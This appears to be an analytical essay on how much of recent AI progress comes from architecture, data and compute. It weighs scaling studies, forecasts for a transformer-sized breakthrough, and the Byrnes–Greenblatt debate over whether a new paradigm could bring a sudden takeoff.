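The gap between LSTM and transformer is about 77 times when extrapolated to the compute of 2017. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical amount of training compute in 2023, it reaches 352 times, even for a transformer with older components and an older rule for dividing up compute. Replacing that rule is the second scale-dependent improvement in the paper. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters.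 Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and text should grow about equally. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones, and by 2023 the newer rule gave a gain of 3.7 times.

The remaining improvements contribute another factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure each one's share of the logarithm of the total. The transformer accounts for 72%, and the Chinchilla correction brings that to 88%. The correction is a change to the training recipe, so 72% is the better figure for architecture. Mixture-of-experts layers, which give a gain of 2 times, would add another 8 or 9 points.

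The experiments therefore support premise 1 in one respect. A new arrangement of computations once produced a gain far larger than any of the small improvements around it, and probably larger than all of them combined. But the gain was this large only at large scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the whole decade's algorithmic progress at a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they allow for better hardware over ten years.

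Mixture-of-experts may be a second case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimated its gain at well above 2 times, one at 7 times with $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other at 20 times with $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both found that the gain increased with compute. If either is right, changes within the transformer family have been worth more than the ablations suggest, so the transformer's share of the total is smaller than 72%.

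A future architecture would also gain the most from a better exponent. If a design only matched the transformer at $10^{20}$ FLOP but had the same relative advantage in exponent that the transformer had over the LSTM, its gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP would be about 200 times. Nobody has found such a design, and small experiments could easily miss one.

### Progress measured from different starting points

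If a gain grows with compute, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the models become 63% more efficient every year, because each increase in compute widens the gap. Compared with dense transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly progress is zero.

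Both figures are correct. The first measures how much compute an LSTM would need to match current models, which nobody building models today needs to know. This year's methods are the relevant baseline for predicting how much better next year's will be, and the 63% does not guarantee any improvement.

A historical rate that includes the widening gap over LSTMs would overstate what researchers could achieve in a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed. Davidson accepts this but thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his invented example, a company measures a gain of 3.3 times. He recommends running the 2026 methods with only the 2025 amount of compute. The 2025 methods would then need 2.5 times as much compute to match them, so the adjusted gain is still substantial. His conclusion depends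 on a guess about how companies calculate their gains, and he asks them to publish the figures.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates the fitted lines to about 65,000 times more compute. The final experiments took three days on eight NVIDIA chips of a type released in 2017. No one has tested the extrapolation by training an LSTM near 2023 scale.

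The fitted exponents have very narrow statistical error bars, but these omit most of the possible sources of error. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction. With the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held at its measured value, the 3,360 figure ranges from 485 to 35,860. With the coefficients held fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, although those extremes contradict the measurements at small scale. In every version, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for most of the gain.

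The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned than the transformers, even though the learning rate was fitted to each design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM recipe from a respected 2017 study, and in one test, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More improvements like this could reduce the gap, particularly if they helped large LSTMs most. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later variants of the LSTM, which might scale better.

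There is likely also an error in the opposite direction, because all the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Attention helps most when useful information is far back in the text, and Ho and colleagues point out that tests with more than 1,000 tokens may show a larger advantage for transformers.

Other research is split on whether architecture changes scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs, but they also cite several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. On balance, the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale seems fairly well supported. The figure of 352 is much less well supported, and a true value several times higher or lower would not be surprising.

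### Why the transformer is worth 7 times in one place and 60 in another

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, though Gundlach and colleagues write that they attributed a gain of 60 times to it. The 60 appears to come from Ho and colleagues' mention of a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That comparison involves a different task and models three years apart, so the 61 includes whatever else improved in those years.

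The 7.2 figure comes from a statistical fit to 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Ho and colleagues found that using a transformer lowered a model's reducible loss by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with added compute that an older design would need about seven times as much compute to make up that difference.

This may be too low for large models, because the fit gives both groups the same exponents and lets them differ only by a fixed percentage. It can therefore barely capture a gain that grows with scale, and its estimate rises only from 6.6 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2 times at $10^{25}$. If the transformer does scale better, the fit has to count the growing part of its advantage as something else, most likely the general improvement of algorithms over time.

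*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes an extreme version in which everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. The method would still report steady algorithmic progress for years. One reader objected that the data include many models trained after 2018 at different sizes and dates, which should in principle allow the fit to separate better algorithms from more compute. But the reader conceded that compute and date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

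Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, has since moved closer to the critics' view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he acknowledges that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few changes whose benefits depend on scale, and that relaxing some assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold. He also raises the possibility that most "algorithmic" progress is really better data.

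### Faster estimates from benchmarks

More recent estimates are higher, and most use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses many tests to place many models on one scale of capability, estimates about a sixfold gain a year. Reinforcement learning and training text that resembles the questions also raise benchmark scores, so the higher estimates are not evidence that architectures have started to improve faster.

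Estimates are higher still for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. In one calculation from benchmark scores, this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Critics replied that newer models have had more reasoning training, that their developers aim more directly at the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. At least one critic still agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catch-up progress.

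Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, is a further complication. If a company uses $10^{26}$ FLOP to train a large model and then $10^{24}$ to train a small one that imitates it, the small model appears to need a hundredth of the compute of an equally capable rival trained with $10^{26}$. This comparison omits the compute used to train the large model, on which the small one depends. Both models can have the same architecture, so the rate of catch-up can be very high without any architectural progress.

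### The case that data did most of the work

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly tested how much data contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare loss because no text is neutral between models trained on different collections.

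Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain, or about 51% a year, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or about 24% a year. The two were mostly independent, so an old recipe gained about as much from new data as a new recipe did. Millidge (2025) had argued for a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He also noted that large companies had begun to adopt bigger architecture changes than they had from 2022 to 2024, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention.

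All the recipes in the experiment were transformers, so its result of 3.7 times measures what refinements to the transformer were worth in a period without an architecture shift. It does not show how much a shift would bring, but it does conflict with the idea that architecture has been the steady source of progress since 2019.

Patel and Han think model research still matters despite their result, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A small experiment doesn't capture that benefit. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm. For both reasons, the ratio of 12 to 3.7 probably overstates the importance of data at the frontier, though nobody has measured by how much.

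### Five kinds of progress

Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and says he is no expert on training language models, divides algorithmic progress into five categories. His figures are mostly rough guesses, but the categories are useful because only two of them involve architecture much.

The first is the core learning algorithm, including the architecture and the optimizer. He thinks the transformer brought a huge gain, and that everything in this category since 2018 has probably added less than another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. That estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the other refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and about 2 for newer refinements they didn't measure. One commenter listed more than a dozen untested techniques from recent Chinese models and argued that a new optimizer, Muon, was worth a factor of about 2 by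 itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these came after the period their paper was meant to explain.

The next category is innovations that make long texts practical, such as grouped-query attention and its successors. Byrnes thinks they are very important but gives no figure for them. Mamba and the hybrids belong largely in this category, so estimates of training efficiency are worst at capturing the kind of architectural progress that is now most active.

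His third category is optimization for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. The commenter's figures support this. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' peak capacity in 2019 and between roughly 40% and 55% in 2024, so years of engineering mostly offset the difficulties of larger clusters. The last two categories are data, including distillation, and changes that add new abilities instead of saving compute, such as reinforcement learning and tool use.

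As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 for $73 in early 2026. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimization and 8 from data. Other splits would fit equally well, but a large contribution from data agrees with what Patel and Han found.

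Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a very different impression in 2025. He guessed that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year and wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, most of which multiply efficiency by around 1.2, some by 2 and, "every once in a while", by about 10. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate and then recovers it, it may record the recovery as algorithmic progress and the chips as extra compute. He may be right, but Amodei has seen unpublished work that Byrnes has not. If 10-fold improvements do occasionally occur inside companies, some could be architectural, in which case the public record would understate architecture's contribution.

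| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures | Bearing on architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | Loss, 2012–2023 | Transformer supplies about a fifth of the log gain |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 | Transformer supplies 72% of the log gain |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | Refinements only, and smaller than the gain from data |
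| Byrnes | About 1.3 times | Judgement on learning algorithms since 2018 | Excludes the transformer and long-text methods |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | Many benchmarks | One total for all software progress |
| Catch-up estimate | 16 to 60 times | Benchmarks already reached | Largely compatible with an unchanged architecture |

### Kaplan's statement

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He gave a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that this limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

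This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Gundlach and colleagues, which is that growing compute drives most of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues took $10^{25}$ FLOP as the budget of a leading model in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most ten times that. According to the fitted exponents, ten times the compute would multiply the transformer's advantage over an LSTM by only 2.4, and would not improve one transformer relative to another. There must have been another source of improvement since 2023, when the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends.

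Reinforcement learning and better data are the obvious candidates, since both improved a lot in those years and neither requires a new architecture. Architecture could account for much of the total Kaplan claims or almost none of it, and Anthropic does not publish its models' designs. A company could find out how much architecture contributed by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with its own recipes and data, at several scales up to the frontier, and testing changes to the architecture separately from changes to the rest of the recipe.

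## Whether a new architecture could bring a sudden jump

The transformer's large advantage over the LSTM took years to reach its full size, because it grew as companies trained with more compute. Premise 1 will matter soon only if somebody finds another architecture of that importance, and the danger would be greatest if its whole advantage arrived at once. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes a bet by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that someone will find a design that is "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Dubach thinks Altman is probably right, because several recent papers prove that the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that more data or compute cannot remove. But state space models also have a provable limit, on copying, and proving that one design has a weakness doesn't establish whether a better design exists.

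### How long the wait might be

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, estimated how long a new architecture might take to arrive. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to people who believe that large language models (LLMs) can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and who conclude that AGI must be far away. He bases his estimate on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years is likely to last about nine more.

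One assumption is enough to derive the rule. Let $a$ be the time since the transformer appeared and $T$ the time still to go until something equally important. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole interval, so that the elapsed fraction $a/(a+T)$ could with equal probability be any number between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds $t$ years exactly when that fraction is below $a/(a+t)$, so

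$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

With $a = 9$, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so the chance of a discovery within three years is 25%. It rises to 50% within nine years and 75% within 27. Alexander does the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The table also includes two later landmarks from his list, but he does not apply the rule to them.

| Starting event | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
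|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The answer therefore depends mostly on which event is chosen as the start. Chatbots and reasoning models did not need a new architecture, and deep learning was a much broader change than an architecture shift. The relevant date for premise 1 is therefore 2017, when the transformer was introduced, which leaves only one example to draw on.

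The exact rule matters less over short periods. If the chance of a discovery were the same every year and the median wait were nine years, the chance within three years would be 21%. Counting past advances gives similar estimates. Alexander's list has two advances as important as the transformer since 2010, or one every eight years, which implies a 31% chance within three years. If the count starts with the neural networks of the 1950s, there are four advances in about 70 years, and the chance falls to 16%.

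All of these calculations leave out what people know about the search for new architectures. Gwern, a writer who catalogs attempts to make attention more efficient, had listed a great many by mid-2023 and judged that none had replaced standard transformers in more than a few niches. Alexander considers whether the easy discoveries have run out, but answers that the number of researchers keeps growing and that AI will soon add to it, so the next paradigm could come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. The record since 2017 doesn't support this so far. The field has grown enormously, but its best-measured architectural result is a hybrid with a gain of 1.5 to 2 times.

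Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) offers a rough check on Lindy's law. It asked about language modeling in December 2025. The transformer was three years old when the question opened, so by Lindy's law it had a little over a one-in-three chance of keeping its lead that long. Forecasters put the chance at 94% shortly before the question closed. One survival at one-in-three odds hardly refutes the law, especially since a hybrid might count as "transformer derived".

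In October 2025, forecasters answering a later Metaculus question (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, compared with about 87% under the rule. But a new architecture needs time to take the lead, so the chance of discovering one by a given date could be higher than the chance of it replacing transformers by then. The question's wording may also matter. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, has shown only a 64% chance that a "Transformer-like" model will lead on the same date.

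A 10% to 25% chance of another transformer-sized discovery within three years is about as precise as this evidence allows.

### From a paper to a large model

The transformer paper appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT, the architecture's first big commercial success, came out in 2022. Alexander attributes most of those five years to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

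Mamba is a partial test of this claim, because plenty of chips already existed when Gu and Dao published it in December 2023. Researchers had trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid by the following year, but NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model came only in 2026. Mamba's gain was small, so nobody had much reason to hurry. An architecture with a hundredfold advantage would get more attention, but it would still need fast code for existing chips, new settings for large training runs, and then about three months of training. One to two years from paper to leading model seems a fair guess.

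Existing chips would also make the gain more abrupt. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage grew with the industry's compute, so the gain came gradually. If a new design's advantage over the transformer grew with compute at the same rate, and the two were equally efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP, the new design would be about 6 times as efficient at $10^{22}$ FLOP, 36 times at $10^{24}$ and 200 times at $10^{26}$. A 200-fold gain equals about five years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, or about three years at the sixfold yearly pace of more recent estimates. A company that already owned the chips could go from a $10^{20}$ FLOP training run to a $10^{26}$ FLOP one in perhaps a year.

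That would be a sudden jump by any ordinary standard. The company would have some warning, because its test runs at $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would show the new architecture's advantage growing with compute. Outsiders might learn of it only when the company released a model.

Alexander expects much smoother progress. He thinks new paradigms have been useful mainly because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving with more compute. In his view, leading companies won't risk a switch while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling does stall, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same point at the same speed. This is plausible if the alternative is about as good as the transformer, but less so if it is 200 times as efficient, since a company that found this in its own tests would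 have every reason to switch before scaling stalled.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden break

Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed case for a break in the trend. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that LLMs will never become AGI and that people will eventually discover a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. Superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain, would follow almost at once. He thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. It would involve a different way of learning as well as a different architecture, so it is a bigger change than an architecture shift. The argument has four premises:

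1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and the human cortex proves that it exists.
2. Training such a system to human level takes roughly one consumer gaming graphics card.
3. Once the approach is clearly relevant to AGI, it needs only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence.
4. That last step takes two years at most, even if no AI helps with the research.

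Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied at length in the comments. He agrees with Byrnes that AI could go far beyond human ability but disputes most of Byrnes's other claims.

### The cortex as proof

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and it had little time to evolve after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories have no practical use today. Byrnes concludes that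 important facts about learning algorithms remain undiscovered.

Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would make a new architecture quick to develop. He writes that most of what makes a modern LLM work would fit in a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of research to work out. He also thinks the brain is much more complex than an LLM, which Byrnes disputes.

Another commenter argued from evolution. Natural selection makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found half of them would have a halfway useful system, so progress would be gradual. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes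 himself replied that half of the brain's algorithm might well do something, but only things that LLMs can already do better.

The cortex is proof that a system can learn language from much less text than an LLM needs, but that doesn't mean it works by principles foreign to deep learning. One commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex), thought the cortex does roughly the same thing as a transformer and that the missing ingredients are elsewhere in the brain. If so, AGI would be an LLM with some additions, and it would probably arrive the way hybrids did, as an improvement to a design that companies already use.

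### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need a thousandth of the training compute that leading LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about $2 \times 10^{22}$. A commenter estimated the brain's computation over a human lifetime at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. At the same rate, the compute Byrnes expects would cost about $13,000. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

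He also expects training to take a couple of weeks on about ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips. If each chip does $10^{15}$ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, ten of them would take about two months to do $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. So he must mean either more chips or even less compute.

He doesn't defend these figures in the essay, but refers readers to an earlier essay for his reasons. He points out that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling curves, so the curves for today's models may not apply to a different learning algorithm. That is a good reason to be unsure how much compute a new paradigm would need, but not a reason to expect a low figure rather than a high one.

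Greenblatt replies that new methods start out inefficient. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. By the commenter's estimate, that is $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than three times what most of the Claude models released in 2026 used. Only a few companies could train it. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody with a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

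This seems to me the most damaging of the objections.

 

Anyone with a promising but inefficient prototype has a strong incentive to run it on more chips instead of waiting until it is efficient. LLMs were scaled up first and made efficient later, with seven years between GPT-2 and the nanochat project that matched it at a tiny fraction of the cost. For Byrnes to be right, the new paradigm would have to go from useless to extremely efficient with no stage in between where extra compute could make up for poor design.

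### The last 30 person-years

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is far lower than others assume. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

Byrnes's main reason is that LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A system that learned as the brain does would get no such head start. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. The new paradigm would likewise look unimpressive for a long time, because people would largely ignore it until it could do something LLMs couldn't, and by then it would be almost finished.

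Greenblatt checked the comparison against the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for the game of Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. That sounds like support for Byrnes, but Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. Comparing programs with different amounts of compute, he estimates that a tenfold increase improved play by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. The distance from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is about 5.5 standard deviations. At three per tenfold increase, covering it takes

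$$10^{5.5/3} \approx 70$$

times as much compute. For AI that is matching top human experts more generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same distance would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, which no company could add in a few months. How steeply ability rises with compute near the human level is thus one of the main points on which the disagreement turns, and for a paradigm that doesn't exist yet, nobody can measure it.

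Greenblatt also doubts that researchers would keep the new method separate from the old one. They could start with an LLM, or give the brain-like system $10^{26}$ FLOP of practice at imitating the best human data. The resulting system would be useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. He argues that a smart person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a person with an imitation module would start repeating it. A mixture that was no better than an LLM would not count against him, because his claim only covers the period after the new paradigm overtakes LLMs.

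Byrnes suggested that LLMs might be to the new paradigm what older Go programs were to AlphaGo. Greenblatt argued that if the comparison holds, LLMs will automate a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm arrives. The new paradigm would then take a year or two to overtake the best people, and would need vast amounts of compute, far more than a small team with a few chips would have.

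In 2026, Byrnes returned to the question of how much work remains after a breakthrough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought. One holds that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that every method has a long tail of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make it many times more efficient. Byrnes belongs to the first school and thinks the history of LLMs supports it, because he credits improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 with less than a factor of 10 in total. He argues that a brain-like system should reach its limit even sooner, since it would depend less on collected data and cheap training runs would allow much faster experiments.

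He rightly calls this weak evidence. It still took thousands of people about eight years to gain a factor of 10. His estimate also excludes data, better use of hardware, methods for long texts and reinforcement learning, which did a great deal to turn the transformer from a translation program into a useful assistant. A new paradigm might need its own equivalents.

### Fast without self-improvement

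Byrnes's fourth premise follows largely from the second and third. If little research remains and each training run takes weeks, the last step can't take long. He puts the upper limit at about two years. At the lower limit, a single training run could take the system past both thresholds in the same week. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

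Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. People who expect LLMs to bring about an intelligence explosion think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will increase optimization power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance would be low under the new paradigm, so progress would be very fast even if optimization power stayed the same. AI systems might also do research on AI, but by the time they were good at it, the critical period would be over.

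His scenario is therefore mostly a takeoff without an intelligence explosion, because AI systems improving AI systems would contribute little to it. It depends on an extreme version of premise 1 and hardly at all on premise 3. If his compute and research estimates were too low but the rest of his argument held, a weaker version would remain, in which the new paradigm produces a large one-off jump and the feedback loop produces the remaining gains.

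### The dispute over continuity

The disagreement is older than LLM chatbots. Eliezer Yudkowsky long expected a small group to build the first very powerful AI, which would then improve rapidly because AI would be so much better than people at AI research. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a much more continuous takeoff, and the two debated the question at length in 2021. Byrnes quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so the world would be changing visibly before the most dramatic period began.

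Christiano's side makes three arguments that bear on a new architecture. First, many people look for technologies that would be very profitable, so a huge and easy improvement seldom stays undiscovered for long. Second, Greenblatt adds that people tend to build a bad version of a technology before a good one. Third, AI has advantages over brains, such as speed and the ability to make copies, and developers can use these before AI reaches human level to make up for whatever it still does badly. The advantages therefore won't all take effect at the moment AI reaches that level. LLMs are a good example, since companies were running them in huge numbers while they still made mistakes that no competent person would.

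Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but he cites wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as counterexamples. Suitcases and baseball bats attracted far less research than AI, so they are weak evidence about a field in which companies spend billions of dollars. The chain reaction is a better example because it depended on physics that nobody had understood earlier, and something similar could be true of the cortex.

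His main rejoinder is that, although any one advantage may come early, a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that keeps the paradigm short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, while still letting it do impressive things. He can't think of one. He also expects that, once researchers understand the brain in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. Greenblatt suggests computational efficiency as the bottleneck, because it takes time to get from an algorithm 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to one that equals it. I think that answers the challenge, though it doesn't settle how long the delay would be.

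Greenblatt also cites investment as evidence. On Christiano's continuous view, massive investment was likely before AI reached human level, while Yudkowsky's sudden view implied almost nothing about it. Greenblatt treats the investment that followed as evidence of about two to one for the continuous view. That would lower the confidence of someone who gave the sudden view a 50% chance to about 33%, but someone who started at 90% would still be about 82% confident.

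Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He puts the chance of a sudden advance equal to at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is close to the 352-fold increase that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for the transformer. These last two estimates are therefore in effect the chances of another advance as large as the transformer, but with its benefits arriving all at once. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

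### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a valuable discovery can remain unmade for a long time. Anyone who proved it would win a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but nobody had done so by June 2025. He allowed that companies might have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it for a decade, but he wasn't sure. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

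The example still supports the narrow point that the failure to find a better learning algorithm is only limited evidence that none exists. Generations of capable people failed to find a proof that was possible all along.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens other parts of Byrnes's argument. He expected LLMs to remain useful research tools, like programming software and search engines, and he described existing human knowledge as the natural ceiling for imitation. But no published text contained a proof until Alpöge and Claude produced one. Mathematics suits LLMs unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until near the end, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the result doesn't show that an LLM could find a new learning algorithm or run a company on its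 own, but it does make LLMs more likely to play a large part in finding the next paradigm.

Byrnes had already addressed that possibility by saying that he cares mainly about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it. But who makes it still affects how sudden the change would be. If LLMs find the new paradigm, they will probably do so at a company with large clusters and many automated researchers, in a world that AI has already changed a good deal. The new system would then have strong predecessors, which could help it improve faster by working on it from the first day. The proof therefore makes an unprepared world less likely, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff less likely.

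### Who is betting on alternatives

Investors have recently put at least $3.8 billion into six companies that are looking for something better than scaled-up LLMs. Several of the companies work on world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes and how actions affect it. The funding figures for Flourish, one of the six, come from Deutscher (2026), *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, and those for the other five come from Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

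| Company | Money raised | Approach | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | $500 million | Learning from the structure of the brain | None reported; expects a breakthrough within five years |
| AMI Labs | Over $1 billion | World models that predict abstract summaries instead of words or pixels | A related model from Meta let a robot move objects it had not seen before |
| World Labs | $1 billion | World models that generate interactive scenes | Scenes that look real but lack a deeper understanding of physics |
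| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data | No product |
| Odyssey | $310 million | World models | Models that its chief executive compares to GPT-2 |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | A design for a strong, light 3D-printed sheet |

None of these results comes close to an LLM at general intellectual work. When two Transformer journalists gave the 3D-printing problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, although neither was an expert. Most of the companies are also not betting on an architecture in the narrow sense. Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the reinforcement learning program at DeepMind, and his plan is about how a system learns, which leaves its architecture open. World models also need huge amounts of data, mainly first-person video of everyday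 tasks, which is harder to collect than text. A shortage of this data could hold back a breakthrough in world models before it produced a jump.

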